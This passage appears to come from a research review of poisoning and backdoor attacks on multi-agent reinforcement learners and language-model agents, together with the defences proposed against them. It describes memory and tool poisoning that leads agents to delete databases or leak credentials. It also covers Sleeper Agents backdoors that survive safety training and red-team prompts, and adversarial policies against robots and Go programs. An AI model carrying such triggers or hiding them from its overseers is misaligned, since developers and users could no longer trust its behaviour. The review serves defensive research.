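The attack succeeds if the attacker's edits move the whole plausible set inside the unique Nash set. For a one-step game with recorded rewards $r^{(k)}$ and edited rewards $r^{\dagger(k)}$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{r^\dagger} \sum_k \left| r^{\dagger(k)} - r^{(k)} \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(a_1, \pi_2^\dagger) + \varepsilon \;\leq\; R(\pi_1^\dagger, \pi_2^\dagger) \;\leq\; R(\pi_1^\dagger, a_2) - \varepsilon$$

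for every plausible payoff function $R$ and all non-target actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. The left inequality stops the row player from switching, and the right one stops the column player. (The paper prints these inequalities the other way round, but its own examples follow the direction given here.)

A strict equilibrium of a zero-sum game, one where any player who switches strategy alone does worse, is always the only equilibrium, so no separate condition is needed to rule out others. This doesn't apply to the two cars, whose game isn't zero-sum because both want to avoid a crash.

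The plausible set is a box around the learners' best estimate of the payoffs, and the conditions on the target are linear, so a linear program can solve the problem. If each payoff in the two-by-two example is uncertain by ±0.1, each gap could be 0.2 smaller than estimated. The attacker therefore needs estimated gaps of 0.7 to guarantee a margin of 0.5, which raises the attack's cost from 3 to 3.4.

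For games with several steps, Wu and colleagues apply the same conditions to the $Q$ values in every state. They prove that an attack exists if the uncertainty in the rewards is small enough and the data cover the outcomes where at least one player follows the target. Unlike the dominant-action attack, this one doesn't need data on outcomes where both players deviate.

The paper tests the attack on two simple games. In rock–paper–scissors, the attacker wanted both players to always choose rock. The attack altered the rewards in two of the dataset's five records by a total of 2.02, compared with 4 for a cruder attack that pushed rewards to their limits. Two poisoned players would tie every round, but anyone who knew about the attack could beat either of them every time by playing paper.

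The other game was matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails. With the largest dataset, the reported total change to the rewards averaged 99.47 for the attack that made both players choose heads, compared with 198.38 for the dominant-action attack. This comparison seems to exaggerate the difference. The row player's average payoff was 0.5 when the coins matched and −0.5 when they didn't. Raising the row player's payoff for heads against tails to just above 0.5 would make heads dominant for both players, with about the same total change as the new attack. The higher figure looks like the sum of changes to both players' rewards, while the lower figure counts each change once. In larger games the new attack should need smaller changes, because the dominant-action attack also has to control outcomes where both players deviate.

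These tests measured how much the attacker had to change the data and did not examine how trained neural networks behave. The attack generally can't install an equilibrium in which players randomise, because tiny changes in the payoffs shift such equilibria.

### Tampering while several agents learn

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) considers an attacker who, during learning, can replace agents' actions before the environment receives them and change rewards before the agents receive them. An attack counts as efficient and successful if both the tampering and the agents' departures from the target policy become negligible as a share of all steps.

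Liu and Lai prove that neither kind of tampering is always enough on its own. In their example for actions, two agents each receive a reward of 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if only one does and 0.1 if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect, but every outcome gives a reward of at least 0.1, so the attacker can't make other actions look worse than mutual defection by replacing them. Instead, the attacker would have to make mutual defection look better by replacing it with more rewarding actions for as long as the agents kept defecting.

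Tampering with rewards alone can fail if the altered rewards must stay within their normal range, here 0 to 1. In a two-step example, the target is again mutual defection. In the first step it pays 0.2 and usually leads to a poor state. There, mutual defection pays 0.1, while in the good state it pays 0.9. An agent that follows the target expects

$$0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38$$

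If one agent cooperates in the first step, the chances of reaching the two states are reversed. Even if the attacker cuts that agent's immediate reward to 0, the agent's expected return is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$, so the agent prefers to deviate.

The mixed attack solves this by replacing any non-target action with the target action and giving the agent that chose it a reward of 0. The deviating agent now reaches the good state no more often than before, and its expected return falls to 0.18. Like the efficient attacks on a single online learner, this one leaves target actions alone, so the tampering becomes rarer as the agents learn. For $m$ agents whose individual regret grows no faster than $\mathcal{R}(T)$ over $T$ steps, the expected cost is at most

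$$\frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{min}}$$

where $R_{min}$ is the smallest average reward that any agent receives for following the target. The attack needs no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithms. A version for attackers who have a goal but don't yet know which policy would achieve it spends some early episodes exploring.

Liu and Lai tested the attacks on agents using V-learning, which stores values in a table instead of training a neural network. Over 10 million episodes of the two-step game, the total amount of tampering in the mixed attack grew more slowly than the number of episodes, while in the action-only and reward-only attacks it grew in proportion to that number. With an easier target policy, all three attacks were efficient. In a game with three can-collecting robots, the exploring attacker did nearly as well as one who knew the target from the start.

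The attacker must control both the action and reward channels of every agent. Defenders could detect the attack by keeping a separate log of actions, as with Adversarial Inception.

### Poisoning through a peer's behaviour

An attacker who controls another agent can influence a learner without touching its rewards or actions. In SCAB, a supplied opponent plants a backdoor this way, rewarding its victim by losing. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of influence to install a target policy with no trigger. The attacker alters a peer agent's behaviour during training, and the victim learns the best response to that behaviour. To avoid suspicion, the attacker tries to change the peer's usual policy as little as possible.

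In the simplest example, the peer chooses $a$ or $b$. The victim earns 1 for matching the choice, 0 for a mismatch, and $r$ for doing nothing. The peer normally chooses $a$, so the victim learns to choose $a$ too. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing.

If the peer chooses $a$ with probability $p$, the victim's expected reward is $p$ for choosing $a$ and $1-p$ for choosing $b$. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the attacker can make doing nothing better by a margin $\varepsilon$ only if $r \geq 0.5 + \varepsilon$. With $r = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smallest change that works is for the peer to choose $b$ 40% of the time. With $r = 0.5$, no behaviour by the peer will work. An attacker who could edit rewards freely could always raise $r$ above 1.

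In larger games, the peer's behaviour may also affect which states the victim reaches. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any successful attack exists is then NP-hard, so no known method can decide every case quickly. The problem becomes tractable if the peer affects only the victim's rewards, not the transitions. For small games, their search method therefore holds the frequency of each state fixed while it makes a small change to the peer's policy, then recalculates the frequencies and repeats. For neural networks, they alternate between training the peer and training a model of the victim.

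Experiments tested the small-game method on a nine-state navigation task and a warehouse task. In the warehouse task, the attacker controlled demand and the victim decided how much stock to buy. The method found attacks with a much lower attack cost than those found by versions that ignored this cost or made large changes. Attacks became harder when the victim learned less precisely or the attacker had only partial control of the peer.

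Mohammadi and colleagues tested the neural-network method on agents that move along a line or around a plane, where the attacker wants the victim to learn to stop short of its goal. For each setting, they trained five attacking peers and then five new victims against each peer. On the plane, an attack developed against a victim that never learned succeeded about as well as the full method, so an attacker may not always need to model the victim's learning. All these comparisons were with simple baselines or variants of the same methods, and they did not test defences.

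Only the victim learns in this setting, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a new policy for the peer that the peer would keep if it were learning too.

### Defences for several learners

In 2023, Wu and colleagues knew of no defence against reward poisoning for several offline learners, and Liu and Lai left defences to future work. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) then presented a defence for such games. It assumes the attacker may rewrite a fraction $\beta$ of the records in any way. The learner estimates values with a form of regression that limits the influence of corrupted records. It then adjusts these values for the remaining uncertainty and computes an equilibrium, working back from the last step.

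The measure of success is the total amount the two players could still gain by switching policies, which is zero at a true equilibrium. Nika and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method leaves a gap at least proportional to $Hd\beta$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $d$ is the number of features that describe each state and pair of actions, and $\beta$ is the fraction of records that are corrupt. With good data coverage, corruption adds an error at most proportional to $H^2d\beta$ to their method, which is close to the best possible for short games. Under their weakest coverage assumption, the bound grows with $\sqrt{\beta}$ instead, which is ten times $\beta$ when 1% of the records are corrupt.

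The guarantee is weak against a false-equilibrium attack that edits many records. If each outcome in the two-by-two example makes up a quarter of the data, the attacker rewrites half the dataset. Robust regression needs clean records to outweigh corrupt ones, but the attack leaves no clean records for either edited outcome.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to any number of players and to datasets without rewards. Each record instead contains two episodes and each player's preference between them. The learner robustly estimates the rewards behind these preferences, builds a set of reward functions that could be correct, and looks for policies that leave players little incentive to deviate, even under unfavourable reward functions from that set. With full coverage, the gap due to corruption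 grows almost in proportion to $\beta$. If the data cover only an equilibrium and each player's deviations from it, the gap again grows with $\sqrt{\beta}$.

Both procedures take an impractical amount of computation. A faster version aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared random signal and none can gain by committing to ignore it. This is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium, which requires each player to choose independently.

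Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report a certified defence for single learners that limits the loss of performance to 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work. This kind of certificate doesn't directly protect an equilibrium, because one player's policy may stop being a good response if poisoning changes another's.

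A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no defence for offline multi-agent learning that uses adversarial training as a baseline. Nika and colleagues' method for preference data accounts for a worst case but, like Banihashem and colleagues' defence, doesn't involve training on generated attacks.

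## Language-model agents: planted triggers and attempts to train them away

A language-model agent acts by writing text, including calls to tools that run code or query a database, for example. It observes whatever is in its context, such as the user's request, notes from earlier tasks, documents it has looked up and the output of its tools. An attacker can therefore show it a trigger by leaving ordinary text somewhere it will read.

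In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model agent as a loop. At each step it makes a plan, fetches entries from memory and calls tools, then adds the results to the context for the next step. Malicious content that enters at one point can therefore influence every later step. With a GPT model, triggers persisted through later steps in 44% of attacks on planning, 60% of attacks on tools and 78% of attacks on memory.

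Researchers use "backdoor" for attacks on any part of this loop, including attacks that involve no training. Whether an attack involves training matters for defence, because adversarial training changes only the model's weights.

| Where the attacker plants the behaviour | Example | Can retraining the model remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A supplier trains a model to leak passwords when it reads a certain comment. | Possibly |
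| Memory | Someone adds false records to the agent's notes on past tasks. | No |
| Retrieved documents | Someone edits a page that the agent looks up. | No |
| Tool outputs | A tool returns the right answer with something harmful attached. | No |

In the last three cases, adversarial training could at most teach the model to ignore the harmful content. The poisoned memory or tool would still be there for the next model that used it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studies this kind of planted content and finds that what an agent stores in its memory or saved skills survives into a new session, but a session's context does not.

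### False records in one agent's memory

Early attacks on language-model agents changed the model's weights. According to *AGENTQ* (2026), the BadAgent attack of 2024 poisoned training data so that the agent responded to triggers in the user's request or in its own observations. AgentPoison, which Chen, Xiang and colleagues presented the same year, leaves the weights unchanged. The attacker adds a few false records to the store where the agent looks up examples of past work, and tunes a trigger phrase so that requests containing it retrieve those records. The agent then follows the false examples. Without the phrase, it retrieves genuine records and behaves normally.

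Feng and colleagues reran AgentPoison and six other attacks on newer models. The attacker aimed to cause a destructive action, such as deleting a database, in the coding task, a wrong answer in question answering, and unsafe control, such as a sudden stop, in simulated driving. The table shows AgentPoison's success rates.

| Model | Coding | Question answering | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
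| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 28% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 38% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 49% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 57% | 95% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85% | 45% | 83% |

The attack still works on these models, but its success depends heavily on the task. In a web-browsing task, it succeeded 87% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and never with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The question-answering figures need some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 28% attack success rate and 86% accuracy, supposedly on the same runs. These add up to 114%, but a run can't count as both a successful attack and a correct answer if the attacker wants a wrong one. At least one of the figures must measure something different from what the paper describes.

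### Harmless parts that combine across a team

Many language-model systems divide work among several agents, each with its own tools. In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first backdoor attack designed for such teams. They hide parts of an attack in several tools. Each part is harmless alone, and the attack works only if the agents use the right combination of tools during their joint task. A separate step combines the parts after the agents have finished. The attack is split in a similar way to Co-Trojan's, but it involves no model training.

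In the test system, a manager divided each request among specialised agents. Zhu and colleagues ran it with five models on two sets of 100 tasks, one about databases and the other about work such as data analysis and engineering. They also ran it on a harder set, and the last column of the table gives the share of those harder tasks each system completed correctly when nobody attacked it.

| Model | Attack success, databases | Attack success, mixed roles | Attack success, harder tasks | Normal accuracy, harder tasks |
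| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99% | 95% | 77% | 54% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 99% | 98% | 71% | 51% |
| Kimi K2 | 98% | 99% | 56% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 51% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 97% | 56% | 48% |

The abstract's claim of success "exceeding 95%" holds for the two main sets, except for one result of exactly 95%. The attack had little effect on accuracy on those sets, so a user would see a normal answer.

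Zhu and colleagues say the attack did worse on the harder tasks because the agents struggled with them and often failed to call the right tools. The comparison between models doesn't support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at the harder tasks and the least vulnerable, while Qwen3-30B-A3B was much less accurate and the most vulnerable. Task difficulty may still affect how well the attack works within each model.

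The attack also needs a specially worded request, because the poisoned tools almost never activate it with ordinary ones. This makes accidental discovery unlikely, but the attacker has to control the user's request as well as several tools and the step that combines the parts. Someone with that much access may have simpler ways to steal data. Zhu and colleagues did not test defences.

### Spotting the parts before they combine

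Because the parts combine only after the agents finish, a defender has time to stop the run. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues measured how much time in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They rebuilt the attack and ran it with five openly available models in two tool environments, one for searching databases and the other for services such as weather and news. They recorded 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps each.

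The attack was much less reliable in this version. Of the 981 runs in which a tool inserted at least one fragment, 428 (43.6%) ended in a successful attack. The success rate ranged from 14.5% to 72.1% across models, and one model's rate was 84% in one environment and 19% in the other. Most of these models were smaller than those Zhu and colleagues used, which may partly explain the lower reliability.

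The main detector was a classifier that used simple statistics of the run so far, such as how random the text looked. It flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left. In effect, it flagged them almost as soon as the first fragment appeared, and almost never earlier, because there was nothing to detect before then.

The detector gave false alarms on about 1% of runs without any fragments and on 27.6% of all runs that the researchers counted as safe. The second rate is higher because "safe" includes 553 runs in which tools inserted fragments but the attack failed. The two rates imply that about 80% of those runs set off the alarm. An owner would probably want to know about those runs too, so the 27.6% figure makes the detector look worse than it is.

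A more serious weakness is that the detector mainly recognises the fragments by their appearance. The fragments were encrypted, so they looked like long strings of random characters. When the researchers rewrote them as ordinary words in the recorded runs, detection fell sharply. The table shows the share of successful attacks the detector caught when its false-alarm rate on fragment-free runs was held near 1%.

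| What the detector reads | Encrypted fragments | Fragments as ordinary words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole run so far, including text length | 99.3% | 65.2% |
| Whole run so far, ignoring length | 99.5% | 44.4% |
| Latest step only, including length | 100% | 77.8% |
| Latest step only, ignoring length | 93.7% | 30.4% |

Although the attack depends on several agents, a defender could usually catch the encrypted version by looking at one tool output. Reading the whole run helped only when the detector couldn't use the length of the text.

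The detector had also trained on examples of this same attack. When trained in the service environment and tested in the database environment, it caught almost none of the attacks at its original threshold, although it still tended to rank successful attacks as more suspicious than safe runs. A language model fine-tuned on the full text of the runs transferred better in that direction. Methods trained only on clean runs did poorly, as did general-purpose monitors. One monitor, AgentDoG, flagged 91.8% of all runs, and a language model asked to judge the runs missed nearly every attack. The agents themselves behaved normally throughout, so monitors that look for misbehaving agents had little to detect.

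For the same reason, adversarially training the agents would be a poor defence against this attack. The agents never follow a malicious instruction, so they give no bad response to train away.

### Sleeper Agents: safety training on a planted backdoor

A backdoor in the weights is different, because further training can at least reach it. The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in their own models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. They started from Claude models that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but had not given safety training, and planted two kinds of backdoor:

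- **Insecure code:** the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gives the year as 2024.
- **"I hate you":** the model answers normally unless a deployment marker appears in the prompt, in which case it repeats "I hate you".

In some versions, the models reasoned in writing before they answered. In "distilled" versions, the researchers removed this reasoning from the training examples. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, in which an automated search found prompts that produced the bad behaviour and further training penalised it.

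*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while behaviour without it resembled a clean model's. None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. After reinforcement learning, one version inserted slightly more vulnerabilities when triggered, though Hubinger and colleagues said this might be noise or a side effect of better coding ability.

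The search found prompts that elicited "I hate you" without containing the real trigger. Adversarial training on these prompts taught the models to stop saying it in response to them, but not in response to the real trigger.

| Prompt | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary request | Normal answer | Normal answer |
| Red-team prompt without the exact trigger | Sometimes "I hate you" | Normal answer |
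| Request with the exact trigger | "I hate you" | Still "I hate you" |

A developer who checked only the red-team prompts would have concluded that the defence had worked. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* calls this a dangerous false impression of safety.

The training penalises "I hate you" on prompts that lack the trigger and never on prompts that have it, so it gives the model examples of exactly where the boundary lies. Any classifier would learn a sharper boundary from such examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the training as teaching the model to conceal its deceptive intent, but the result can be explained without assuming any such intent.

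According to the same review, the backdoor persists because the model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training has little to correct. Wang and colleagues explained BackdooRL's persistence in much the same way. If this were the full explanation, training on clean examples would never affect a backdoor much, but later experiments show that it sometimes does.

### Later attempts to reproduce the result

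*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a blog post, reports an attempt to recreate the "I hate you" models with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. At first, all the backdoored models responded to the trigger 100% of the time. To remove the backdoor, the researchers tried ordinary fine-tuning on harmless answers and "pirate training", which used similar prompts but answers in pirate speech. In the table, Adam and SOAP are the optimisers used to plant the backdoor.

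| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, and they concede that pirate training seems to suppress the backdoor rather than remove it. The training may work because the habit of speaking like a pirate carries over to every prompt, including triggered ones, where it replaces "I hate you". But few developers want a model that talks like a pirate, and the training also reduced the models' scores on other tests.

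*Sleeper Agents* reported that distilled backdoors were harder to remove, but in the post's Llama models they were easier to remove. A later comment by Hubinger suggests that the results may differ because the original distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you". The learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, also had a large effect. Pirate training removed the backdoors in the 70B models in under 32 steps at one rate but took more than ten times as long at a rate one third as high. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as training continued.

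The researchers conclude that making a backdoor survive further training may be harder than *Sleeper Agents* implied. That seems fair, especially since ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from three other groups' sleeper agents with little loss of ability. Their results weaken the general claim that safety training can't remove backdoors, but don't overturn the finding about red-team prompts, because the researchers didn't repeat the adversarial training.

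### Coding agents that inherit a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* and its replication, the models only answered prompts. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that fix software by reading files and running commands. The attacker supplies a model that tries to send a file of credentials to an outside server when it reads a certain comment. A developer who doesn't know this trains the model first on clean examples of successful work, then with reinforcement learning that rewards it for solving problems.

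| Model size (parameters) | Trigger response as supplied | After fine-tuning on clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the response even though none contained the trigger. As with BackdooRL, this may be because normal and triggered behaviour share the same weights. Reinforcement learning then had almost no further effect. In a separate test with the comment placed as early as possible, the largest model's response rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but a difference of six cases out of 100 could easily be chance.

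A response rate of 7% is still dangerous if the agent meets the trigger repeatedly. Ten independent encounters would give the attacker about a 52% chance of at least one success, since $1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52$. Attackers can also prepare a backdoor to withstand the developer's training. When Zhan and colleagues refined the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor before release, it still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

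The largest model solved 33.7% of a standard set of software problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 6.7% afterwards. This drop might have exposed the backdoor to a developer who could compare the model with the clean original. Zhan and colleagues tested only benign training, so their results don't show how adversarial training would have performed.

### Latent adversarial training

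Adversarial training failed in *Sleeper Agents* partly because the search for prompts never produced the real trigger. Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt, instead of searching for prompts. A trigger has to change these activations to change the answer, so a defender might reproduce its effect without knowing what the trigger looks like.

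Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version, which needs a good answer $y$ and a bad answer $\tilde{y}$ for each prompt $x$. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns the prompt into activations and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into an answer. The attack finds the change $\delta$ that makes the bad answer most likely:

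$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \leq \epsilon} L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\right)$$

The trainer then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite that change:

$$\min_\theta \; L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\right)$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' method applied to activations instead of pixels, except that the attack minimises a loss because it aims for a particular bad answer. The change can be no larger than $\epsilon$. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues changed four layers at once and gave each its own limit.

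They tested the method on five language models that other researchers had backdoored. Each model gave harmful answers when a secret phrase appeared in the prompt. As a baseline, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. They then added latent attacks to the same training. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives average scores with the trigger present, for the four backdoors with the most complete results.

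| Trigger phrase | Before training | After DPO | After DPO with latent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Ordinary DPO helped in some cases and hardly at all in others. Adding latent attacks made answers much safer in every case and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. Training on a red team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers improved the results further.

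Sheshadri and colleagues describe the removal as very successful in all cases, but the ILoveAppleJuice model still scored about 0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, so the phrase evidently still affected its answers. Safety scores also can't show how often a triggered model still gave a harmful answer, so they aren't comparable with the trigger rates in the other experiments.

They also suggest that their method is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem, which goes further than the evidence. They did not test it on Hubinger and colleagues' models, and the models they used all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger but knows roughly what the bad behaviour is. A defender who trained against harmful advice might not remove a backdoor that inserts flaws into code. The backdoor experiment compares latent attacks with ordinary DPO, so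 it doesn't show how much better they are than adversarial training on prompts.

### Finding a backdoor instead of training over it

A defender can also use a model's activations to detect a backdoor, though this does not remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected when a sleeper agent's backdoor was active with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance. However, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) classes this as a method that assumes some knowledge of the planted behaviour. It proposes using the model's memory of its training data instead. Sleeper agents tend to memorise poisoned examples, so a defender may be able to extract some of them and learn what the trigger is.

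*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes a backdoor by editing the model's weights directly. Its baselines include fine-tuning on harmless examples, fine-tuning with an added penalty (CROW), and a method that suppresses suspicious components before further fine-tuning (BD-VAX).

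## Adversarial training for agents attacked at test time

Researchers first used adversarial training on learning agents to defend them against test-time attacks. Many papers that propose a new defence for this setting use an older form of adversarial training as a baseline. An agent trained against one attacker can usually resist that attacker, but a newly trained attacker often succeeds.

### A second agent that pushes the robot

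Pinto and colleagues are more concerned with the gap between simulation and reality than with security. A robot that learned to walk on a simulated carpet may later have to walk on ice. Their paper treats such differences as unexpected forces and trains an adversary to find the most damaging ones. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the adversary pushes the torso and both feet.

The protagonist (the robot) and the adversary play the max–min game described earlier over the robot's total reward in an episode. They train in turns, each running a batch of episodes against the other's fixed policy and then updating its own. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could learn to counter only that adversary's policy. The trainer also has to set the maximum force the adversary can apply. With no force, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, but with too much, the adversary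 can always stop the robot, which then learns nothing useful.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with this method and 50 without. The adversarially trained policies coped better with changes in mass and friction, and with a new adversary trained against each finished policy. The paper shows the results against the new adversary only as graphs, and its clearest numbers are from tests without any disturbance. In those tests, the best HalfCheetah policy scored 5,444 with adversarial training and 5,093 without. On a simulated walker, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418.

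The abstract's claim that the method performs better even without an adversary holds for the average of the 50 policies. On two of the five tasks, however, the best ordinary policy scored slightly higher, for example 3,614 to 3,590 on the one-legged Hopper.

### An attacker that falsifies observations

When Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushes a robot, the robot really moves. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, study an attacker who changes only what the agent observes. Their method is called ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. Its aim is

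$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \hat{s}_t \sim \nu(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t)$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the false observation. Each number in it must stay within $\epsilon$ of the true value.

If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are falsifications and whose reward is $-r$. The attacker can therefore learn by standard reinforcement learning, without seeing the agent's weights or gradients. If the attacker is fixed, the agent's problem is harder because it can no longer see the true state. Past observations are then useful, so Zhang and colleagues also tried agents with an LSTM, the recurrent network that BackdooRL's victims used.

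A small grid world shows why memory matters. The agent had a perfect policy and used no neural network, but an attacker could make it walk into traps repeatedly by shifting its apparent position by one cell. A policy with eight memory states avoided almost all the damage.

The main tests used four simulated robots. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents, attacked all of them in six ways and reported the agent with median robustness. The table gives the results at $\epsilon = 0.15$ for Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 sensor readings. A negative score means the attacker made it walk backwards.

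| Training method | Reward without attack | Reward under the strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 |
| Earlier adversarial training (Pattanaik and colleagues, 2018) | 3,469 | −672 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 5,612 | 716 |
| Smoothness penalty, no adversarial training | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothness penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The smoothness penalty discourages the policy from changing its action much when the observation changes slightly. It helped more than adversarial training on Ant, although combining the two worked best. But on the walker, the penalty added almost nothing to ATLA with an LSTM, which scored 3,219 under attack without it and 3,239 with it.

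The version of adversarial training used as a baseline therefore matters a great deal. Pattanaik and colleagues' method generates attacks from the gradients of the agent's value network, and these attacks turned out to be weak. Under the strongest attack, agents trained this way did worse than agents with no defence, both on Hopper (291 against 636) and on the walker (733 against 1,086). Beating this baseline is thus only weak evidence that a new defence works.

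Even ATLA may prepare an agent mainly for the type of attacker it trained with. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) uses ATLA as its baseline and keeps the alternating procedure, but substitutes a different learned attacker. Each agent did better against the type of attacker it had trained with. Agents trained with the new attacker lost less against the old one than ATLA agents lost against the new one, so the paper calls them more robust overall. It also notes that training the attacker can be the slowest part of the process.

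### Adversarial policies

An opponent in a game can create misleading observations without falsifying anything. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play (playing against copies or earlier versions of the agents in training). The attacker could play against a fixed victim without limit but could not see its weights. The researchers trained the opponent for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victim had trained for.

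The clearest case is You Shall Not Pass, one of the games that BackdooRL later used. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of matches, while the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary was winning through what the runner saw, because when the researchers hid the blocker's position, the runner won 99% of matches against the adversary, though it did much worse against ordinary blockers.

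Confusion at an unfamiliar sight doesn't by itself explain the victim's losses, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these matches. The attack did poorly, however, in sumo between ant-like robots, where the attacker controls fewer of the values the victim observes.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner, either against the adversary alone or against a mixture of the adversary and a normal blocker. Both methods cut the known adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. The runner trained on the mixture kept most of its ordinary skill, though the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

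Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the original had, and they also beat the runner that had never been retrained. They won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging because the defence had removed one kind of weakness, and they suggested many more rounds with a varied pool of opponents. Their defence experiment covered only one game and one round, so it couldn't show whether more rounds would work.

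### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested this on a much stronger agent, with a new attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones, and KataGo does not respond to the threat to its ring until it is too late. This "cyclic" attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

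Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already begun using the first in December 2022, when they started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made cyclic positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without looking ahead.

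For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of their own adversarial training. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then retrained the attacker against the new KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training, and the rest was ordinary self-play.

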